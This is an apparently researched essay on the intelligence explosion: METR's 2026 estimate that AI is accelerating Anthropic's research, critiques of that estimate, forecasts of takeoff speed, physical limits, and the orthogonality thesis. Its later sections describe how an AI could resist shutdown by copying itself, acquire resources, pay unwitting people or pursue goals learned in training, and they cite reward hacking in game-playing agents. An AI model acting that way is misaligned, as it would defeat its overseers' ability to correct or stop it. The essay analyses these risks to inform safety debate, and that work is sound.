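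METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement applies only to well-specified tasks.

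METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Both the 1.9 and the 80 per cent are very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The evidence for the 80 per cent is weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster, which removes an obvious alternative explanation. It also says that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace. But staff estimates have the faults described above, and better ideas from people or more computing power for experiments could still have contributed to the acceleration. METR itself lists causes other than AI as one reason its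 estimate might be too high.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replies that the redactions do make METR's work harder to check, but that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap.

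METR disclosed its own conflicts of interest too. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. Still, its findings don't seem to have matched its expectations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

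### Other ways to get a steeper line

Scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, published before METR's report, lists a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, and more training compute. METR's finding on the growth of compute addresses only the last of these.

The possibility of catching up is hard to dismiss. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR also says that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. The acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times across all the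 versions of the analysis METR tried.

A single jump can also look like a steeper line. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, and one year the company also starts building a larger kind of model, which adds a one-time 10 points. That year's gain is 25 points, about 1.7 times the usual, but the next year's is 15 again. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

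Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had given in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. However, there are only a few of these models, and their training runs ended between July and October. A few points at the end of a line can change its slope a lot, and it will take several more models to show whether the new pace lasts.

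AI progress has sped up before because people found a better method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People could have invented reasoning models without help from AI.

The tests are also becoming less useful, because once a model answers nearly every question correctly, a better one can't score much higher. METR says this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. A later update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

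I think the report makes it likely that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. The size of the speedup is much less certain, and the figure of 1.9 looks more precise than it is.

### Why a factor of two isn't the threshold

Much of the discussion of METR's report has been about whether AI's speed-up at Anthropic has passed a factor of two, because the company uses that figure in its safety policy. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and calling it plausible that the company had exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

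METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

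A twofold speedup is a sensible threshold for a warning, because risks that arrive twice as fast leave half the time to prepare. But whether the loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research, not on reaching that threshold. A company could become ten times as fast and then slow down again, and another that has gained only 20 per cent so far could be in a loop that is slowly accelerating.

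### Naam's case that nothing unusual is happening

Naam made the best-documented case against such a loop in his September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He pointed out that the public capability index was rising steadily, that OpenAI's own data showed little progress on real research tasks, and that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's report weakens the first point but barely affects the other two.

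Progress on Epoch AI's public index looked steady. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 since 2024. But the index covers only released models, and METR saw faster progress partly because it could include models that Anthropic hadn't released. The best score could also rise steadily while a company behind the frontier sped up.

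Naam replied to METR later in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but says that much of this was the company catching up with the frontier. He also cites Garicano and Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. The catching-up explanation is reasonable for the past year, and it fits METR's lower figure for all developers. It will become less convincing if Anthropic maintains the new pace after it has caught up.

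Naam's second point rests on data OpenAI published in September, which give AI's monthly success rates on tasks of different lengths inside the company from January to July. In November he added newer figures from OpenAI and similar ones from Google. In these figures, AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Task lengths estimated from the capability index are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

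Some gap was to be expected, because METR times its benchmark tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast. The gap Naam reports is much larger than that. METR's study of Anthropic doesn't close it, since AECI also relies on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR says this is one reason it may be overestimating the acceleration, and Naam's figures suggest that this concern should be taken seriously.

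But Naam's figures are consistent with AI speeding up research. They measure how often AI finishes a task by itself, whereas Anthropic staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting people. An assistant that can be trusted only with 16-minute tasks still saves a researcher hours if there are dozens of them to do. The trend in the figures may also be misleading. If researchers give AI harder work as the models improve, its success rate on tasks of a given length can stay flat.

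METR published no estimate of the loop's strength to compare with Naam's five to ten. It says it saw no strong diminishing returns, which would count against him if the evidence were public. For now, his figure and the much smaller gap that Cunningham and colleagues calculated both remain possible.

### "The explosion has begun"

Some readers of METR's report concluded that an intelligence explosion is under way or about to start. Mowshowitz writes that there are "no clear bottlenecks in the way" and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year off. METR was more careful, saying only that it hadn't seen evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It added that it wasn't confident in this assessment, that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and that it might have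 missed some.

People use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses, which adds to the confusion. The Indian Express defines it as an AI system designing its successor with no human help, which hasn't happened. In the broader sense, AI does some of the work that produces better AI, and that has been happening for a while. This broader kind can go on for years without an intelligence explosion, but someone who hears that recursive self-improvement has started may easily conclude that an explosion has started too.

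One year of faster progress can't show that the speedup sustains itself. Two companies could both reach 1.9 times their old pace this year, and METR's measurement would be the same for both. The figure might then rise to 2.5 next year and 4 the year after at one company, without faster growth in staff or chips, while at the other it might rise to 2 and then fall back to 1.5. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further and considers even faster acceleration a significant risk, which gives some reason to worry that Anthropic is like the first company and a good reason to keep measuring.

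### "No explosion so far, so the argument is refuted"

Machines can so far do only part of AI research, so the opposite conclusion doesn't follow. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested couldn't answer the research questions either.

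If AI can be trusted only with tasks of a few minutes, it is a long way from taking over AI research, so no intelligence explosion is due yet. A sceptic who relies on Naam's data to make this point cannot also argue that AI already does the research and no explosion has followed.

The absence of an intelligence explosion so far counts against people who said today's systems would already have caused one. If AI came to do nearly all AI research, with about the same number of chips, and progress still slowed down, that would count against the argument for an intelligence explosion.

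## How fast and how far an explosion would go

Even if AI research begins to accelerate by itself, superintelligence could still be months or decades away. Writers on the subject call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff", and they disagree widely about how long it would take. Good's argument doesn't require the explosion to happen overnight, go on forever or be impossible to stop, though many people imagine all of this when they hear the word.

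### Explosions and fast takeoffs

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, points out that recursive self-improvement and a fast takeoff can each happen without the other.

An explosion could have a slow takeoff. Suppose the returns parameter, r, is 1.2, and software efficiency is doubling once a year when machines take over the research. Progress accelerates from then on, but the first thousandfold improvement takes more than six years. The next billionfold takes less than three. If r were still 1.2 but the machines started out doing ten times as much research as the people they replaced, every stage would take a tenth as long, and the first thousandfold improvement would take under eight months.

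A fast takeoff without recursive self-improvement would need human engineers to find a method that very quickly takes a system from below human level to far above it. AlphaGo Zero, which used a learning method designed by people, did this at Go in three days. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by people could produce big enough leaps before recursive self-improvement begins.

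Paul Christiano predicted a slow takeoff and also called an explosion "very likely". The two claims are compatible because he used "slow" in an unusual sense. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by 19 per cent a year, about six times as fast as the world economy grew in the 2010s. Christiano expected even faster growth to follow, so anyone who cites him as a sceptic about explosions has misread him.

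Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues consider this very unlikely, because computing power is limited and a new model takes about three months to train. They add that in one model of takeoff, it lasted months even under very aggressive assumptions. But they also say that developers could test some improvements to an already trained model within a day, and that selected improvements of this kind have helped as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Training time therefore makes an overnight takeoff unlikely but doesn't rule out sudden jumps.

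### Years of progress in one year

Forethought measures AI progress by effective training compute, which has recently grown about tenfold a year. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of 100,000-fold growth within a year without more hardware, which would be five years of progress at the recent rate. The estimate assumes that labour can replace computing power fairly well.

Davidson and colleagues also describe a faster scenario, which they find fairly plausible. Software improves at least a millionfold within months, which would take six years at the recent rate. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in designing and making chips, so hardware starts to improve quickly before software progress slows.

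One estimate, offered as a limit rather than a forecast, puts the theoretical top speed at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling roughly every day. One reason given is that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day. Nature can therefore copy small brains quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

These multiples may feel smaller than they sound. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. At that rate, five years of progress in one year would amount to fewer than two such jumps.

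Progress in AI is also different from progress in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses "a century in a decade" of progress and treats the intelligence explosion separately from the technology and industrial explosions that might follow it. An AI company could do five years of software research in one year while medical trials still took as long as they do now.

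### Forecasts after METR's report

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect an explosion much sooner. Five days later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have AI do all its research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If both arrived in 2027, they would be less than a year apart.

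The group used several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027, but only after the forecasters discard every simulated future that doesn't match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI in November 2026.

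That speedup rests on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, with progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives a speedup from AI of 1.24 times. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching 1.7 by November. The model's forecasts may have been too low, but METR's figure could also be too high, in which case the group has kept the wrong simulations.

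AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but changes of several years within twelve months show that the evidence does little to narrow down the date.

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the length of a takeoff by dividing the route to superintelligence into milestones. For each gap between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would need and how much AI would speed them up. If people would need eight years to cross a gap, and AI made progress 4 times as fast at the start and 16 times as fast at the end, crossing it would take between six months and two years. The method makes the assumptions easy to see, but nobody has measured the human research time or the speedup for systems that don't exist yet.

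Christiano's views have also become more urgent. In three public lectures in November 2026, published with an introduction as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he predicted much faster gains within a year or two. He says any number for the risk is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model or comparable past event to calculate it from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that companies will build AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. Patel summarized his view as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government.

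This could be a fast or a slow takeoff by Christiano's 2018 definition, depending on how quickly the world economy grew. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and the economy doubled during 2028, the takeoff would count as fast, because no four-year doubling would have come first. If a lack of factories and robots held the economy back, output might double over four years before it ever doubled in one, and the takeoff would count as slow even though AI had passed human ability within months.

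Others are less convinced by the same evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Naam says the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

AI could take over AI research next year and still improve slowly afterwards, if returns to further research were poor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

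None of these forecasts describes an unstoppable takeoff. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, and they call for an industry-wide pause. A takeoff lasting months would need chips, electricity and a series of training runs, all of which people could withhold at the start. Stopping it might still be hard, and Hutter thinks political and market forces may already have made a singularity unavoidable, much as a spaceship near a black hole might be able to escape in principle but lack the engines. His claim is about how people will behave and is not part of Good's argument.

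### S-curves and physical limits

Critics like Modis are right that exponential growth eventually flattens into an S-curve, since nothing in a finite world grows for ever. But an intelligence explosion could still have large effects before it levels off, just as an ordinary explosion can destroy a building before its fuel runs out.

What matters is how far above the human level the curve flattens. Take a quantity that starts at 1, which we can call human level, and would double every year if it had no ceiling. With a ceiling K, the standard S-curve gives its value after t years as

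K × 2^t / (K − 1 + 2^t)

| Ceiling | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 506 | 999 |
| 1 million | 32 | 1,023 | about 512,000 |

All three rows are S-curves, but only a ceiling of 2 prevents anything worth calling an explosion. After five years, the other two curves are almost identical, although their ceilings differ a thousandfold. You therefore can't work out where the ceiling is from the early part of the curve, or from knowing that one exists.

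Physics limits how energy-efficient ordinary computers can become. Landauer's limit is the least energy that such a computer must use to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips could become about a million times more energy-efficient before reaching this limit, but only about a hundred times more with the current kind of technology.

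The human brain is also well short of this limit. It runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase roughly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second at Landauer's limit. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, an ideal computer could do 700 to 7,000 times as many operations on the same power. Estimates of the brain's capacity are rough, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but they don't suggest that brains are close to the limit.

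The limit on software is much harder to estimate. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top humans will take 10²⁹ operations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore be a 100,000-fold improvement. They guess that a further ten-millionfold improvement might be possible, "with very wide uncertainty". The total, a trillionfold, would equal about four jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if the recent relationship still held.

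A higher ceiling also allows a higher top speed, because progress has longer to accelerate. With r at 1.2, a thousandfold improvement in software only about triples the speed of progress. A trillionfold improvement would make progress a hundred times as fast, provided the time needed to train each model also shrank.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

Walsh argues that intelligence might have limits. Some would be physical, since no machine can send signals faster than light or predict when a radioactive atom will decay. Others might emerge from complexity. For example, the observed link between the size of a primate's brain and the size of its social group suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh admits there is no reason to think human intelligence is near the limit, but says there is also no reason to think it is far below.

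Light travels about 2.5 million times as fast as the quickest nerve signals, so the physical limit on signalling speed is far above the human level. But limits on signalling speed and energy use are limits on computation, and even unlimited computation might add little intelligence.

Hutter uses a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for its average performance across environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer could run, gets the top score. Intelligence by this definition has a ceiling, which at first seems to make an intelligence explosion impossible.

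His simplest example is noughts and crosses. Anyone who has learned the best strategy can't be beaten, so a million times more computing power wouldn't produce a better player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take far more computing power than anyone could build, so in practice programs can keep getting closer to it.

The choice of scale can make a bounded quantity look explosive. Suppose a chess program is scored out of 1. If you measured its intelligence as 1/(1 − score) instead, a program that improved from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 would go from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion, because the program gets only slightly better each time. He adds that a tiny advantage could still decide who wins, as a split second does in a race, though he admits the analogy is weak.

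The ceiling also depends on the task. Adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but at chess, Felten's estimate of 3600 for perfect play is about 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached. An intelligence explosion depends on the ceiling for AI research, which nobody has estimated. Hutter sees no good argument that people are near the top of the scale in general, but says he can't rule it out. The objection from limits could therefore be right, but little evidence supports it.

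### More speed or more intelligence

Hutter also distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. If you sped up a simulated mind and its simulated world by the same amount, nobody inside would notice. If you sped up only the mind, it could think for longer about each thing it saw, and would probably make better decisions. But it would receive less new information for each hour of thought, so the benefit might run out, as it would for an artificial researcher waiting weeks for an experiment. Speeding up only the world would give the mind more information and less time to think about it.

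Hutter calls an intelligence explosion with fixed computing power implausible, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this, and in his view a faster algorithm that gives the same answers isn't obviously more intelligent. But if training takes less computing power, a developer can use what is saved to train a more capable model on the same chips. How far this could go depends on the returns to research, which his argument doesn't measure.

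### Predicting moves and predicting results

The strong event horizon thesis fails for chess, because a spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still expect it to win. Such forecasts can be very reliable. The best chess programs had ratings of about 3450 when Felten wrote, and the best human rating is about 2880. If the two ratings are comparable, the program should take about 96 per cent of the points against a human with that rating.

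The forecast works because the spectator knows that the program is trying to win, that it is better at winning than its opponent, and that the rules allow only a few results. With a superintelligence, we might know only that it is better at achieving its goals than anyone opposing it. We could then expect it to succeed without knowing what its goals were or what the world would look like afterwards. The thesis is therefore right that many of the details can't be predicted, but wrong that nothing can be known.

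Some predictions about a superintelligence don't depend on knowing its exact goal. It could not send a signal faster than light or run an ordinary computer on less energy than Landauer's limit allows. Hutter expects that in a society of competing artificial minds, those that sought more computing power would tend to spread. His prediction depends on competition, so it might not apply to a single system or to minds that people had stopped from copying themselves.

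Hutter nevertheless thinks that people watching from outside would eventually understand very little. They might record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further and further behind. He adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so the activity of very intelligent minds might too. Even then, he says, people could monitor some coarse physical properties. They could see factories being built and measure the heat from data centres without understanding any of the messages inside.

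Our ability to predict would also fade gradually. People can test an AI system that is slightly better than they are at research, check many of its results and make reasonable guesses about what it will do next. As systems became more capable, people would learn less from such checks, and their forecasts would depend more on knowing what the systems were trying to do.

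## Goals, control and whether the danger depends on an explosion

Good's argument is about how capable machines could become, not what they would do with their abilities. But people who find predictions of doom absurd often reject the explosion too, and people who believe in the explosion often assume that it would bring either doom or paradise. A reader of *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, by contrast, accepted that an explosion was plausible and would have a massive impact, but doubted that it would happen within 150 years, because they expected people to insist on intermediate stages first. None of these claims implies that the impact would be good or bad.

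### The orthogonality thesis

Some people who expect a singularity believe that machines will become kinder as they become more intelligent. Dvorsky, writing for Gizmodo, lists this as a myth. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, which can serve any purpose. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

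Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire supports the thesis. But the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because a strong enough desire could outweigh any motivation from a moral belief. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and skill at planning is what would make a machine powerful.

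### Whether a machine would change its mind

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument for extinction risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A superintelligence that escapes human control would need general intelligence like ours, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at reaching a given goal. They imagine a program that plays Go and realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, and ask why it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

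Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a machine could consider changing its goal and decide against it. Its current goal is the only standard it has for comparing goals. If a paperclip maximiser considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would judge each option by how many paperclips would result, and would usually keep its goal.

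A paperclip maximiser might change its goal in unusual circumstances. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offers the maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) presents counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis that depend on the machine's environment. These refute a strong version of the thesis, that intelligence and goals combine freely in any environment, but not a weaker version, that almost every combination is possible in some environment.

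Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has a stable final goal, and he admits that this makes part of his defence slightly circular. People revise their goals without an obvious fixed standard, and AI systems might too. But a machine's revised goals might be no better for us. Müller and Cannon's objection removes the danger only if reflection would lead every sufficiently intelligent mind to goals acceptable to people, and they don't show that it would.

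Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue that a superintelligence might discover the moral truth and act on it. Häggström points out that this also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent be able to learn the moral truth, and that knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers call the view that moral judgements motivate people "internalism".

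Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. About 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent internalism. If the two answers were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both views. The true figure is probably lower if, as Dung thinks, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. The survey can't settle who is right, but it shows that this argument relies on a disputed combination of views.

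Dung argues that even strong internalism wouldn't make us safe, because benevolence still wouldn't follow from intelligence. Strong internalists accept that someone can discuss ethics expertly without feeling any pull to behave well. They only deny that such a person sincerely judges anything to be wrong. A machine could therefore write the world's best ethics papers and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that it hadn't meant what it wrote.

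### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis establishes that a superintelligence could have terrible goals, but not that it probably would. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (Cooper, 2022) argues that defenders often blur the difference. In an online poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When Cooper worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. These samples are tiny, but the mistake is easy to make because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

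It is a mistake to argue that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal incompatible with human survival because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with it. That would follow if developers picked goals at random, but they don't, just as engineers don't arrange a car's atoms at random. The danger depends on how reliably developers can give a system the goals they intend, and the orthogonality thesis is not about that.

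Cooper suggests several reasons why high intelligence and acceptable goals might tend to go together. Nearly all developers want AI that doesn't harm people. They might also find it easiest to copy human brains, along with human motives, or discover that a system can't model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the separation of intelligence from values highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument is a good reason to expect evolved minds to have values, but not to expect those values to include kindness to other species.

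Dung finds some support for the separation in current AI research. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for certain results, and they can train capable systems on almost any reward. Some programs trained to play video games have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing as intended. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether skill at a wide range of real-world tasks could also come from almost any reward. The likelihood of bad goals is still disputed.

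### Danger without malice

The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, but he argues from this that we have little to fear. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compares the fear that intelligent machines will enslave us to a fear that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize our cattle. He argues that people want to dominate their rivals because they evolved through competition, and that a designed machine need not want this.

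Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, but a machine could still seek power as a means to another goal. Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, help with almost any final goal. Häggström's examples of such intermediate goals include acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a use for our metal and electricity, and it could take them without hating anyone or being conscious.

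Pinker calls the paperclip story self-refuting because he thinks a machine clever enough to rearrange matter would be clever enough to understand what people meant by an instruction. But understanding an instruction is different from caring about it, as his own distinction between being smart and wanting something implies. A machine might know exactly what its developers meant and still pursue a different goal it had acquired in training.

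He also says that people wouldn't give a machine control of the universe without testing it. This argument is better, but it assumes that developers will have time to test it and that the machine will behave the same way after the tests.

### The off switch

People could perhaps turn off a machine that misbehaves. Pinker recalls that in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronaut Dave disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. He also quotes Naam, who points out that a superintelligence would need factories, materials and energy to build better chips for itself. Pinker concludes that without human cooperation it would be an "impotent brain in a vat".

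Switching off an AI system works if people notice the problem, can reach every copy and are willing to do without the system. A capable system might have a reason to prevent this. As Bostrom explains, an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own survival. Software can also copy itself, so losing one computer might not matter to the system as long as another copy kept pursuing the same goal. Getting people to cooperate might not be hard either, since a system with money could pay people who didn't know what their work was for.

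Bostrom claims only that this reason to keep running applies under a fairly wide range of conditions. A machine whose sole goal was to answer a question by Friday would have little reason to keep running after that. Developers may be able to build systems that don't resist being switched off, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be impossible to stop. But people's ability to turn off ordinary software is weak evidence that they could turn off a system that understood their plans and was better at planning than they were.

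### Merging with the machines

Another comforting belief is that people will merge with the machines and so share in whatever they achieve. In Gizmodo, Dvorsky replies that implants and mind uploading will develop much more slowly than AI, mostly for ethical reasons. That is plausible, and medical trials would add to the delay. He also says that an explosion would begin suddenly in one place, leaving the rest of us as bystanders. His second point depends on a fast takeoff, and a slow one would give people more time to merge.

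Even if merging were possible, it wouldn't guarantee that everyone shared the gains, because somebody would decide who got the implants and what they cost. It wouldn't avoid the problem of goals either. If the artificial part of a merged mind did nearly all the thinking, the outcome would depend largely on that part's goals.

### Outcomes between paradise and extinction

A superintelligence could bring something between paradise and extinction, though people often assume it must bring one or the other. Häggström discusses a strange example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the moral truth were that only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine that acted on it might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produced the most pleasure. Human brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure, so the machine would kill us even though its morality was correct. Bostrom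 suggests a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and animals and convert the other hundred billion galaxies.

Less exotic outcomes than paradise or extinction are also possible. People might live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, or a few owners might keep most of the gains. Good's argument doesn't require one machine to take complete control and pursue a single goal without compromise, though imagining such a machine makes paradise and extinction look like the only options.

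### Whether the risk needs an explosion

AI can do harm without an intelligence explosion, although many critics think that refuting the explosion also refutes the case for worrying about AI. Müller and Cannon treat superintelligence beyond human control as a premise of the argument for extinction risk. Yet they accept that highly capable AI could do very significant damage without superintelligence or a singularity, if people designed or used it badly. In 2026, AI agents caused security incidents without any intelligence explosion.

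Those incidents were far from an existential catastrophe, but a larger loss of control might not need an explosion either. In the top-rated comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, Vladimir Nesov argues that what matters is whether human values continue to shape the future. If people altered their own minds or experimented on uploaded brains, their values might drift slightly with each change, and they would lose control "slowly but just as irrevocably". Nesov does expect AI to cause an intelligence explosion, but he regards it as one of several reasons the problem is urgent.

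AI could have a similar effect without anyone altering a brain. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another because machines made each a little better, until nobody understood the work well enough to take it back. Nesov's argument shows that losing control doesn't have to be sudden. He gives less reason to think that a gradual loss would be irreversible, since people would have years to notice it and object. But they would have to agree on which changes were losses, because human values have always changed.

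The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks that steady progress may have the same result as an explosion. In his introduction to Naam's September 2026 essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" either way. In November he added that in about three years AI had gone from being unable to add numbers reliably to solving problems too hard for human mathematicians, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion. He saw no obvious reason why an explosion would be more dangerous than progress like that. But in *My thoughts on AI safety*, he says he is not very afraid that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity.

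Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would help against an explosion. Halving the pace of progress might delay one from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, and safety research would fall behind as soon as it began. But he accepts that a slowdown might help safety research keep up with steady progress. So by his account, people would have a better chance of managing steady progress than an explosion, even if both eventually produced equally powerful machines.

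Speed matters because testing, correcting mistakes and passing laws all take time. Suppose developers need three months to test a model thoroughly, and a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, developers can finish testing each one before the next appears, and the law comes into force two generations late. If a new generation arrives every month, a model is three generations old by the time its tests are finished, and the law is 24 generations late. Developers may also have used a faulty model to build its successors before anyone finds the fault. They could wait for the test results before building the next model, but they would lose most of their speed, and their competitors might not wait.

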